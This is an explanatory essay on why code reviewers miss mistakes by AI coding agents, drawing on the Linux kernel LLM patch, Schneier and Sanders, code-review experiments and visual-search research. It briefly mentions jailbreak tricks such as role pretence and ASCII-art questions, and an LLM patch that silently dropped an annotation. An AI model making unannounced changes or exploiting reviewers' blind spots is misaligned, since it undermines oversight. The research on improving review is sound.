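# Why reviewers miss mistakes that do not follow human patterns, and how to design for them

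## What code review does and how people predict mistakes

In code review, one or more programmers read another's change to a program before the project adopts it. They either accept the change or send it back with comments, and the process repeats as needed. On GitHub and similar sites, the author submits the change as a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the code base. Many projects also run continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests every proposed change, so the code usually compiles and passes its tests before reviewers read it, and their job is to find what those checks missed.

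For most of the history of code review, the author of the code was another person. Increasingly, the author is a coding agent, an AI system that reads a code base, edits it, runs commands and submits changes. Reviewers learned what to look for from code written by people, and it is an open question how well that training carries over to code written by agents.

### A patch to the Linux kernel

A small case from 2025 shows where the trouble might lie. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reported that version 6.15 of the Linux kernel contained a patch that a large language model (LLM) had written in full, down to the changelog describing it. The patch went in under the name of Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, who had reviewed the model's work. A maintainer then accepted it. (Kernel developers mostly mail patches to maintainers instead of opening pull requests on a website, but the maintainer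 does the same job as a reviewer.)

The patch also dropped the `__read_mostly` annotation from a hash table. This annotation marks data that the kernel reads often and rarely writes, so that it can be stored in memory away from data written more often. CI was unlikely to detect the change because the code compiles and behaves the same without the annotation, and at worst runs a bit slower.

The maintainer also missed the removed annotation. He explained in *ReviewGPT*, a comment posted under LWN's report as nevets (2025), that he thought Levin had written the patch and would not have removed the annotation without mentioning it. On reflection, he thought the removal was probably harmless, since the table is used only for trace output, but that it should have been a separate patch.

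The maintainer was using a mental model of Levin. A mental model is a working picture of how another agent behaves, including where it is likely to go wrong. Experienced reviewers decide which lines to skim based on what they know a colleague handles reliably. The maintainer's model of Levin was sound, but Levin was not the author of the code. The silent removal was an unexpected mistake, meaning one of a kind, or in a place, that the reviewer considers unlikely based on their mental model of the author.

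Levin also missed the removal, and he knew that a model had written the patch. Replying as sashal (2025) in *No disclosure for LLM-generated patch?*, he said that he wrote `hashtable.h` and had felt comfortable sending the patch because he knew that file. His miss fits the definition of overreliance, which is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, but the definition doesn't explain why he missed it. He may not have expected a model to remove an annotation without being asked, he may have read quickly because he knew the file, or the removal may be easy to overlook in anybody's patch.

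AI-written mistakes might get through review because they are of a kind reviewers don't expect, because there are more mistakes, or because reviewers read the code less. People often conflate these explanations, but they call for different remedies, and a single patch isn't enough evidence to distinguish them.

Another reader in the discussion, excors (2025), offered the first explanation, that reviewers assume good faith and look for the errors that good-faith humans typically make, which they have learned to recognize over years of debugging their own and other people's code. He was responding to the view that only the correctness of a patch matters and that the tools behind it are not that relevant. As a counterexample, he cited Jia Tan, the contributor behind a notorious backdoor, whose new patches nobody would read as they would read anyone else's. Levin was less convinced by the case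 for labelling. He noted that kernel developers had been sending in patches generated by older tools for more than a decade, and asked why labelling should start now. As of August 2025, LWN reported, kernel developers had still not agreed on when an author must disclose the use of an LLM.

### What people expect of human mistakes

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders made the general version of this argument in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, an essay first published in IEEE Spectrum and posted on Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, in January 2025. They start with the safeguards that societies have built against human error, which work because somebody knew roughly what would go wrong. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff write on a limb before surgery and count the instruments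 afterwards.

According to Schneier and Sanders, people expect four things of human mistakes:

- They come at the edge of what a person knows. Most people would make mistakes in calculus.
- They cluster, so a person who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong.
- They wax and wane with conditions such as fatigue and distraction.
- They often come with admitted ignorance. Someone who is bad at calculus is also likely to answer "I don't know".

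A code reviewer could use each of these expectations to decide where to look more closely. The reviewer has reason to read a newcomer's first change to the payment system more slowly than a veteran's tenth, to recheck the other loops after finding one sloppy boundary check, and to look again at all of a change rushed through just before a release. A comment such as "not sure this handles time zones" gives the reviewer a place to start. These expectations save work because they let a reviewer concentrate on the code more likely to be wrong and still catch a fair share of the mistakes.

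In the essay, Schneier and Sanders argue that LLMs break the pattern. They write that LLM errors come at seemingly random times and spread more evenly across subjects, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. A model also sounds just as confident when it is wrong. Schneier and Sanders say these mistakes are set apart by their "weirdness", not their frequency or severity, so the claim could be true even of a model that makes fewer mistakes than the person it replaces.

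If they are right, a reviewer who sees a model do the hard part of a task correctly learns much less about the easy part than if a person had done it. In their example of a business problem, someone who has seen that the model understands what makes a product profitable still needs to be sure it won't forget what money is.

The essay argues from examples and reports no measurements, so the claim still needs testing. Later sections cover experiments that compare AI and human mistakes. Ray Dillinger, commenting under the essay, warned that models trained two years apart make different mistakes in different proportions, so a defence built around one generation's errors may be outdated by the time it is ready. A description of those errors may become outdated for the same reason.

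Schneier and Sanders also undercut the strong version of their own thesis, by listing ways in which models err rather like people:

- Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's answer a great deal. The same is true of people answering opinion polls.
- Models lean towards whatever was common in their training data, guessing "America" when the question is about somewhere more exotic. The authors compare this to the human availability heuristic, the habit of going with the first thing that comes to mind.
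- Some models remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle.
- Some of the best tricks for getting a model to break its rules are ordinary social engineering, such as pretending to be someone else or saying the request is only a joke. (Others would fool no human, like spelling out a dangerous question in pictures made of text characters.)

This list matters for review because, according to the paper, existing safeguards should work on whatever part of AI error is human-like. For the rest, the paper suggests two lines of work. Developers could train models to make more intelligible mistakes, for instance by penalizing the baffling ones more heavily. Or people could build checks that suit machines but that a human colleague would not tolerate, such as asking the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers.

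### What review is for

Any claim that reviewers miss AI mistakes needs a baseline, which is how many mistakes they catch in human-written code. They catch fewer than an outsider might guess, partly because much of what review accomplishes has nothing to do with bugs. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bird and Bacchelli observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and sorted hundreds of review comments by hand. People gave finding defects as their main reason for doing reviews, but the reviews were less about defects than they expected. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) lists other goals from earlier research: spreading knowledge through the team, keeping people aware of each other's work, and building a sense of shared ownership.

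In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) studied how code changes between first submission and acceptance. They examined more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to do code review and found that only two, ConQAT (a toolkit for monitoring software quality) and GROMACS (a molecular simulation package), reviewed every change. They classified over 1,400 changes from these two projects by hand.

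About 75% of the changes concerned maintainability, meaning how easy the code is to read and modify, and about 25% altered what the program does. The maintainability share ranged from 69% to 81% across the three samples. The largest category was edits to code comments, at around 20% of all changes, and renaming made up another 10%. If anything, the 25% overstates bug-finding, because the researchers counted a change as functional whenever it could have been classed as either type. Khojah and colleagues cite the same paper for a functional share of 15%, but the share was higher than that in all three samples.

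Beller and colleagues also found that in two of their three samples, the median task went through review with no changes. In ConQAT, where they could test it, who reviewed the code made no significant difference to the number of changes. The developers attributed this to long collaboration, and one was convinced that the review process had created "a very common understanding of the way we code". Reviewers on a team like that have very good mental models of the people whose code they review. The data can't show whether they also share blind spots, because they count only what review fixed.

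### Experiments with planted flaws

To measure what reviewers miss, researchers have to know where the flaws are, and the simplest way is to plant them. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 participants, most of them working developers, a Java change of about 140 lines for managing employees' vacations. They did not tell participants that the study was about security. Every version contained an ordinary bug in a corner case and one of two security flaws.

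Eighty participants got code with a SQL injection flaw, the standard textbook vulnerability. The program pastes a user's input straight into a database command, so a malicious user can add their own commands. The other 66 got code that never checks a quantity, so a user can enter a negative number and profit from it. Both flaws arise because the program trusts its input, and the same principle fixes both.

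| Planted flaw | Found in first review | Found only after a warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (80 reviewers) | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 (19%) |
| Unchecked quantity (66 reviewers) | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 (68%) |

Participants knew from the warning that the change contained a vulnerability, but not what kind. Two thirds of those whose change contained the unchecked quantity still couldn't find it, though the code fits on a few screens.

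Participants who spotted the injection mostly said that it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before. One wrote that any SQL statement makes them consider injection. These reviewers were using a mental model of human-written code, which helps them find familiar kinds of flaws but leads them to overlook unfamiliar ones. The evidence is not conclusive, because the injection is also visible in a single line while the flaw involving a negative number takes some working out, so the design can't fully separate familiarity from difficulty. Lack of effort seems a poor explanation, since just over half of the participants (76 of 146) found the ordinary bug, and finding it did not significantly predict finding the vulnerability.

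In a follow-up, *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether reviewers can find such flaws when they are looking for them. They had 150 participants review a 160-line change that registered users for a web service, and told them to assume that the code compiled and passed all its tests, which is roughly what a reviewer knows after a clean CI run. The change had two flaws. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm that cryptographers broke long ago.

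Of the 33 people who got no special instructions, one found the password leak (3%) and seven found the MD5 problem (21%). A one-sentence instruction to focus on security raised these rates to 46% and 61% in a group of 41. Two further groups got the same instruction plus a security checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with seven items tailored to this change. Both lists contained items that pointed to the planted flaws, but neither improved detection significantly.

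The only participant who caught the password leak without being told to look for security problems worked at a bank that circulates warnings about sensitive data in logs. Others said they had been reading for structure and readability, or had assumed that someone else would do a separate security assessment. Reviewers' expectations evidently matter a lot, but more than half of the participants who were told to look for security problems still missed the leak. Many of those who missed the MD5 flaw said they lacked the knowledge to spot it. Participants who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the leak.

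These percentages are not reliable detection rates for real projects, because the participants were volunteers working on unfamiliar code, with nothing at stake but a five-dollar donation to charity. Records from real projects avoid that problem, but nobody has a full list of the flaws that were there to find. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) covers 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects and identifies 413 vulnerable changes. This shows that review catches security flaws, but not what fraction of them. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* reports that in Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome browser, files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable. This is probably because risky files attract more reviewers, but it still makes the number of reviewers a poor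 measure of safety.

Review also becomes less thorough as a change gets bigger. The Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) reanalysed data from 219,476 pull requests in 138 Java projects on GitHub and found that the number of review comments falls by around 16% with each successive file. At that rate, the fifth file in a pull request draws about half as many comments as the first. Comments are only a rough proxy for attention, but a flaw in the fifth file may survive because fewer people were still reading closely.

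## Why a mistake the reviewer does not expect is easily missed

Reviewers learn from experience with human authors to look for the faults they think likely, and to judge how closely to read a change by surface signs such as tidy naming and sensible comments. Either habit could lead them to miss an AI author's mistakes, even if the AI makes no more mistakes than a person does.

### Dividing an hour of review

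An example with made-up numbers shows how the first habit can fail. A reviewer has 60 minutes to review a change, which may contain mistakes the reviewer expects and mistakes the reviewer doesn't. If the reviewer spends t minutes on either class, the probability of finding any given mistake in it is 1 − exp(−t/20). Returns diminish, because the reviewer finds 63% of the mistakes in a class in the first 20 minutes and 63% of the remaining ones in the next 20.

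With a human author, 90% of the mistakes are of the expected class, so the reviewer spends 50 minutes on that class and 10 on the other. The reviewer misses exp(−50/20), or 8%, of the expected mistakes and exp(−10/20), or 61%, of the unexpected ones. Since unexpected mistakes are rare, the overall share missed is only 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 61%, or about 13%. The best split, at which an extra minute would catch as many mistakes in either class, is about 52 minutes and 8, which is not noticeably better than 50 and 10.

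Now suppose a coding agent writes the change and makes exactly as many mistakes, but half of them are unexpected.

| Author | Minutes on expected / unexpected mistakes | Share of mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Person (10% unexpected) | 50 / 10 | 13% |
| Agent (50% unexpected) | 50 / 10 | 34% |
| Agent (50% unexpected) | 30 / 30 | 22% |

The share of mistakes missed rises by 21 percentage points. About 12 of those points come from looking in the wrong place, and the reviewer can eliminate them by splitting attention evenly between the two classes. The other 9 come from the mistakes being spread out. Neither class is more likely than the other, so the reviewer gains nothing by concentrating on one, and a reviewer who knows the agent perfectly still misses 22%.

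Teaching reviewers how agents go wrong can therefore recover only part of the loss, and recovering the rest takes more time or another kind of check. In this example, a reviewer needs about 80 minutes to get back to 13% if they split the time evenly, and more than two and a half hours if they keep the old five-to-one split.

You can't tell why mistakes got through from their number alone. A reviewer who spends 30 minutes instead of 60 on a person's code, divided in the same proportions, also misses 34%. So a change in the kind of mistakes can have the same effect as a shorter review. An agent that made the ordinary mix of mistakes, but two and a half times as many, would also get about as many past a full hour's review as the agent in the second row.

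The example leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. Someone checking the logic of a function will sometimes notice a missing check by chance, so looking in the wrong place does less harm than the example suggests. But an unexpected mistake may be harder to recognize even when the reviewer is reading the right line.

### Rare targets

Research on visual search offers some support for the idea that people miss what they seldom see. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) warned about tasks such as screening luggage for knives and mammograms for tumours. Their observers looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. When tools were rare, they also gave up faster on images without one.

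Later studies have mostly confirmed the effect and clarified what changes when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated sensitivity, which is how well people can tell a target from its surroundings, from the criterion, which is how much evidence people need before they report one. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but it shifted the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there". If reviewers behave the same way, one who notices an odd line may dismiss it because that sort of bug is rare, and more time to review wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

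The experiments more relevant to code review mix common and rare targets in one search, since a reviewer looks for familiar and unfamiliar faults in the same pass. Earlier studies found that people miss the rarer target more often, and *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* replicates this in a continuous task. Mixing the targets helps to separate the effect of rarity from tiredness, slips of the hand and giving up early, which should affect both targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, which compares people searching for targets at 10% and 50% prevalence. Mind wandering might explain why people miss more when all targets are scarce, but it explains less well why they miss the rarer of two targets in the same session.

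Reviewers can miss a mistake because it is rare or because it is hard to spot, and the experiment where they caught SQL injection more often than an unchecked quantity did not clearly separate the two. *How did I miss that* separates them better, in a laboratory model of the incidental findings that radiologists overlook. Observers searched for specific targets and for targets defined only by category. When the two were equally common, observers missed 9% of the specific targets and 23% of the categorical ones, so the categorical targets were harder to begin with. When categorical targets made up only a fifth of the total, observers missed 5% of the specific targets and 37.5% of the categorical ones, so rarity widened the gap. The experiment had only 12 observers, though the difference was large.

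The effect can be extreme when targets are very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study by Mitroff and Biggs in which players of a search game spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

The laboratory figures may overstate the problem for reviewers. Caruso and colleagues found a bigger shift in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they were right. They also found smaller shifts in larger studies, so the published effect may be inflated. In one road-hazard task they cite, the effect appeared only with feedback. In some simple sorting tasks without feedback, the bias reverses, and people count borderline items as members of the rare category. Code reviewers seldom get an immediate verdict on each approval,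 so their situation is closer to the experiments without feedback. Some laboratory misses are also hasty keypresses, which people can correct if they are allowed to change their last answer.

Where the effect does occur, it is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and others tried seven remedies, and only occasional bursts of trials with feedback and many targets made people find more rare targets. These bursts also produced more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports some success with scattering known targets through the search, but people mostly got better at finding the kind of target they had practised on. A team that planted known bugs to keep its reviewers alert might likewise find that they mostly got better at catching the kinds of bugs it planted.

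### Unexpected objects in plain view

People can also fail to notice a fully visible, unexpected object when they are paying attention to something else, which is called inattentional blindness. In the best-known medical experiment, Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in five sets of CT scans. The last set contained an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 missed it. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it.

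*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews this study and its successors. In the largest of these studies, de Cassai and colleagues put a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray in an online survey of 699 anaesthesiologists and residents, and only 34 reported it.

*The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) tested radiologists with a real abnormality rather than an image of a gorilla. Fifty radiologists had to mark lung nodules in a series of CT scans. The last scan also showed a breast mass 9.1 cm across, which 33 of the 50 (66%) missed. Fifteen missed swollen lymph nodes in the same scan. Neither years of experience nor skill at finding nodules predicted who would notice the mass.

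Thirty other radiologists looked at the same scan with a checklist of possible findings, and only one missed the mass. This shows that the mass was easy to see for anyone who considered it, but because the checklist included "a breast mass", we can't infer how well an open-ended search would have gone.

Strictly speaking, missing an unexpected bug is not inattentional blindness. Hults and colleagues reserve that term for missing objects that people have no reason to look for, and they exclude tasks where people know that something else may turn up. Williams's radiologists had instructions to mark nodules, but a code reviewer's job is to find whatever is wrong. Even a bizarre bug is therefore part of the task, and the rare-target experiments are the closer match. The difference matters because Hults and colleagues expect experience to help people divide their attention among things they know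 might appear, but doubt that it helps with the truly unexpected. For that, they suggest adding a reviewer with different expectations.

Applying any of this to code is an inference. Reading a code change can take an hour, while searching a picture takes seconds, and the flaw may be a missing line rather than something visible. Even research on written text came late. In *Don't blink* (2021), Kates, Perche and colleagues wrote that nobody before them had studied inattentional blindness in people reading written radiology reports.

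Knowing what to look for helps a code reviewer but is often not enough, because the reviewer must also work out what the code does. In the second experiment by Braz and colleagues, reviewers asked to focus on security were, by the researchers' estimate, eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability, but most of them still missed the password leak. In contrast, nearly every radiologist with a list found the mass.

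### Priming code reviewers

In *Primers or Reminders*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested the attention mechanism directly on code. They gave each of 85 developers one of two Java changes, both containing three planted bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half the developers saw an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out one of the two bugs of the same type. The researchers predicted that these developers would find the other bug of that type more often and the bug of the different type less often.

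The comment on the first change was about a method that would crash if its caller passed in a null (an empty value). Reviewers don't normally check for this because they assume the caller has already checked. The comment on the second was about an ordinary corner case, where the program returned a wrong answer for an unusual input.

| Bug still to be found | With the comment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
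| First change: second null parameter (same type as comment) | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First change: wrong result (different type) | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second change: second corner case (same type as comment) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second change: null value (different type) | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the first row shows a significant difference. The comment multiplied the odds of finding the second null parameter by about 12, though with so few people the plausible range is 2 to 68. Without the comment, reviewers missed a bug that most of them could recognize when reminded of it. Some said they had concentrated on the logic, and others said they generally assume a method won't receive bad input. The null value in the second change wasn't a parameter, so that assumption didn't apply, and most reviewers found it with or without a comment.

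Spadini and colleagues also point out that null errors are reportedly the most common bug in Java programs. So reviewers may not look for a mistake even when it is common. The rare-target experiments don't capture this possibility because they vary frequency. In code review, conventions about who should check for a mistake can matter as much as how often it occurs.

Reviewers who saw a comment were not significantly worse at finding the different bug, so the other half of the prediction failed. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments act as reminders and do little to distract. But their participants had no fixed time limit, so they could look for one kind of bug without taking time from the other. In the hour-long example, time spent on one class of mistake leaves less for the other.

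The result is still weak evidence that there is no trade-off. In both changes, reviewers found the different bug less often when there was a comment, and a fall from 82% to 67% would matter a good deal if a larger study confirmed it. The researchers argue that more participants would have revealed at most a trivial effect, but 38 people are too few to establish that for the first change.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code either unaided or starting from an existing review that ChatGPT had written or appeared to have written. Those who started from a review concentrated on the places it had flagged, possibly at the expense of the rest of the code. A full list of comments may well steer a reader more strongly than a single remark.

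### When clean code stops being a clue

Besides choosing what to pay attention to, a reviewer decides how much to trust a change, and the signs they rely on may not mean the same thing when an agent wrote it.

As another illustration, suppose 20 of 100 changes by human authors are defective. Careless work tends to look careless, so only 8 of the 20 defective changes (40%) look clean, compared with 64 of the 80 sound ones (80%). This means that 8 of the 72 clean-looking changes (11%) are defective, as are 12 of the 28 rough-looking ones (43%). The reviewer therefore has good reason to skim the clean-looking changes and read the rough-looking ones more slowly.

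Now suppose that 20 of an agent's 100 changes are defective too, but all 100 read clean. The chance of a defect after a clean reading is still 20%. A reviewer who applies the rule learned from people believes it is 11%, and so underestimates the risk by almost half. This can happen even if the agent's mistakes are no more frequent or strange than a person's, because a reviewer who has relaxed lets ordinary bugs through.

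A reviewer who learns the right defect rate will no longer be overconfident, but still won't have rough-looking code as a clue to where the defects are. With human authors, closely reading only the 28 rough-looking changes would cover 12 of the 20 defects, while closely reading 28 of the agent's changes at random would cover between 5 and 6 on average. The problem remains even if some of the agent's code looks rough. If 90% of its defective changes and 95% of its sound ones look clean, a clean-looking change still has a 19% chance of being defective, compared with 20% for all its changes.

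This mechanism has less experimental support than the one about attention. Some developers in the study by Spadini and colleagues said they had missed a bug because they assumed the tests covered all the corner cases. They had taken the presence of tests as a sign that part of the checking was done, which was misleading for that change. However, the developers gave these explanations after the fact, and the researchers didn't vary the tests.

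A vision experiment shows that people can carry a habit into conditions it no longer suits. In *A salient, expected target in an unexpected setting can produce inattentional blindness*, observers searched for a circle among rings with small gaps. The task was hard, and they missed 37% of the circles. On the 33rd trial the gaps became much wider, which should have made the circle easy to find, but 36% of observers still missed it. On later trials with the wide gaps, the miss rate fell to 5%.

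The observers adjusted quickly, but the new display made it obvious that the task had changed. When an agent's code reads like a careful colleague's, the reviewer sees no sign in it that the old rule no longer works.

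## Experiments on how people predict where an AI will fail

A reviewer whose habits come from human-written code could, in principle, build a new mental model for an AI author. Several experiments test how well people do this by asking them to predict where a system will succeed or to decide whether to use it. The experiments measure when people choose to rely on an AI, not whether they spot a mistake in front of them. They are still relevant to code review because a reviewer's predictions help determine which lines the reviewer reads slowly.

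AI failures are hard to predict mainly because AI systems fail at some tasks that people find easy and succeed at others that people find hard, a pattern researchers call the jagged frontier. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) traces the term to a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which GPT-4 helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made their work worse on others that looked similar. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives another example from 2023, in which human respondents scored 92% on GAIA, a set of questions meant to be conceptually simple for people, and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Joshua Gans argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if users can't tell where it is reliable.

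People seem to expect an AI's performance to be much more even across topics than it is. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. The researchers chose AI systems that were as accurate as people on each topic. Participants who got no feedback guessed that the AI would beat them by 3.0 points per set and another person by 0.8. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less from topic to topic.

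Other participants saw the real scores after every set. They adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

### How people generalize from one answer to another

Nobody can try a model on every question, so users see a few answers and guess how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the way people make these guesses the human generalization function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), the probability a person gives to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to a different question, x′.

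They use a hypothetical example to show why this matters. A weak model can do only arithmetic. A strong model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The strong model is at least as good on every question. However, someone who tries the weak model may correctly conclude that it can do only arithmetic, limit it to that, and never get a wrong answer. Someone who tries the strong model may conclude that it is good at maths and give it all three kinds of question. If there are equal numbers of each kind, a third of the answers will be wrong.

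To find out how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey with questions from 79 tasks in two standard sets of LLM test questions. Each participant first estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly. They then saw whether an LLM had answered another question correctly, and could revise their estimate. In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people didn't revise it. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would lead people to revise their estimates, and used more of those pairs in later rounds. They collected 18,972 judgements in total.

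People's generalizations were fairly predictable. When shown two questions, only one of which had changed people's minds, BERT identified the right one about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline that used only whether the earlier answer was right. BERT also predicted that people were more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to score eight LLMs. A model scores b, the probability people gave it of answering correctly, for a right answer and α(1 − b) for a wrong one, so a wrong answer earns more credit when people doubted the model. The researchers average these scores and rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1. The weight α sets how much wrong answers matter. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), a threshold of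 50% at α = 1 and 99% at α = 99.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. When mistakes are more serious, the score depends mostly on how much people doubted that the model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. People were slightly too confident in GPT-4 on those questions, and the same thing happened with Llama-2. For example, people who saw an LLM keep track of which footballers had swapped positions became more confident that it would solve an almost identical problem, but Llama-2 solved the first problem and got the second wrong.

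The evidence for this reversal is limited. GPT-4 trails Alpaca by only 0.013 at the 99% threshold, and each score is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, so a larger sample might change the order. The beliefs are also BERT's estimates of what people would think after seeing one answer, not the beliefs of people who had worked with GPT-4.

GPT-4's lead at the 50% threshold doesn't show that people understood it better, either. Someone who gave every question a 60% chance would score 0.48 on a model that is right 40% of the time and 0.56 on one that is right 80% of the time, without knowing where either model fails.

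A smaller test in the same paper more directly examines whether people predict AI mistakes less well than human ones. It used high-school chemistry and logic questions, and participants knew that some answers came from people and some from AI, but not which. When they were confident that a person would answer correctly, they were usually right. Their confidence was less clearly related to how well LLMs performed. The human answers came from just 15 people, but *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* reports a similar gap in a laboratory experiment, where participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately than a generative AI's.

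The models in the survey are now several generations old, and users' expectations may have changed as much as the models have. Some newer evidence suggests human judgement can be a decent guide to where a model will fail. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether LLMs could predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences, and had experts rate how difficult and how feasible each prediction was. The models did better on the questions the experts rated as easier and more feasible, but the models' own confidence was a poor guide. However, the experts were rating the questions and didn't have to generalize from a model's earlier answers. They also knew the field, unlike most people judging a random exam question.

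### Simple and random error boundaries

People can learn where a system fails if the pattern is simple enough. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) study this through the error boundary, the line between the inputs a system handles correctly and those it gets wrong.

In one experiment, people played a game in which they decided whether boxes on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Players who accepted Marvin's advice gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could also press a "compute" button, which always gave the correct answer but paid nothing. The researchers assigned the defects at random, so players couldn't learn to judge the boxes themselves and could only make money by learning when to trust Marvin.

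One player's Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, she stopped trusting Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones. Once she had learned to override those, she made a mistake on a red one again. She took about 45 rounds to settle on the actual rule, even though it involved only two features, size and shape, and she found out after every round whether she had been right.

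Players did worse when the rule was more complicated, such as "red squares and small circles" instead of "red squares". They also did worse when the boxes had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.

Players had more trouble when Marvin's errors were partly random. When Marvin was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the boxes that fitted the rule, and always right about the others, the share of players making the best choice still rose during the game. When Marvin was also wrong about 15% of the boxes that didn't fit the rule, that share stayed close to half and barely improved.

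The payoffs may explain part of that result. With a 15% error rate, accepting Marvin's advice on a box outside the rule earned only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so players had little reason to trust it even if they had worked out the rule. Each condition also had only 25 players, and the researchers removed the worst-performing quarter to filter out spam, which probably makes learning look easier than it was.

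Bansal and colleagues note that errors that follow a strict rule can still look random to a user if the rule depends on something the user can't see. For instance, a coding agent might make a certain mistake only when a relevant file is missing from the text it was given. The reviewer sees only the finished change, so the mistake seems random.

Code reviewers also rarely get the immediate feedback that the players had. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that people overestimate and underestimate AI systems, and that repeated use doesn't fully correct these errors because it is hard to learn what a system can do.

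### When an update moves the errors

A user's knowledge of where an AI system fails can become wrong when the system is updated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital. She has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

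In the most extreme case, the more accurate system does much more harm. Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients and knows the old system well enough to catch all 50 of its mistakes. The new system makes only 20 mistakes, but she misses them all because they are all on elderly patients, for whom she accepts its advice without checking.

The researchers tested this in the Marvin game. Players played 150 rounds, and an update halfway through raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players the update was compatible, meaning it fixed some old errors and added no new ones. For others it was incompatible, so Marvin started making mistakes on boxes it used to get right.

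The table shows how this works for a player who has learned that Marvin gets blue squares wrong. The compatible update is the researchers' example, and the incompatible one is made up for illustration.

| Box | What the player does | Marvin before | After a compatible update | After an incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small blue square | Overrides | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Large blue square | Overrides | Wrong | Right | Right |
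| Small red circle | Accepts | Right | Right | **Wrong** |
| Large red circle | Accepts | Right | Right | Right |

After the compatible update, players at worst waste effort on large blue squares. After the incompatible one, they lose 16 cents on every small red circle until they notice. In the experiment, compatible updates raised players' scores, while incompatible ones left players worse off than if Marvin had never improved.

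A more accurate update isn't automatically compatible with the version it replaces. The researchers trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital or unpaid loans. The larger training set always made the classifier more accurate, but the new version was right on only 40% to 76% of the cases the old one had got right. Penalizing new errors during training made updates more compatible, with little loss of accuracy at first and then increasing losses.

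These were small classifiers, and a new coding model may repeat more of its predecessor's successes. But a team that changes models every few months could face the same problem, and its reviewers might not know that the model has changed. They would then have no reason to recheck the kind of code they had learned to trust.

### Working around a planted failure

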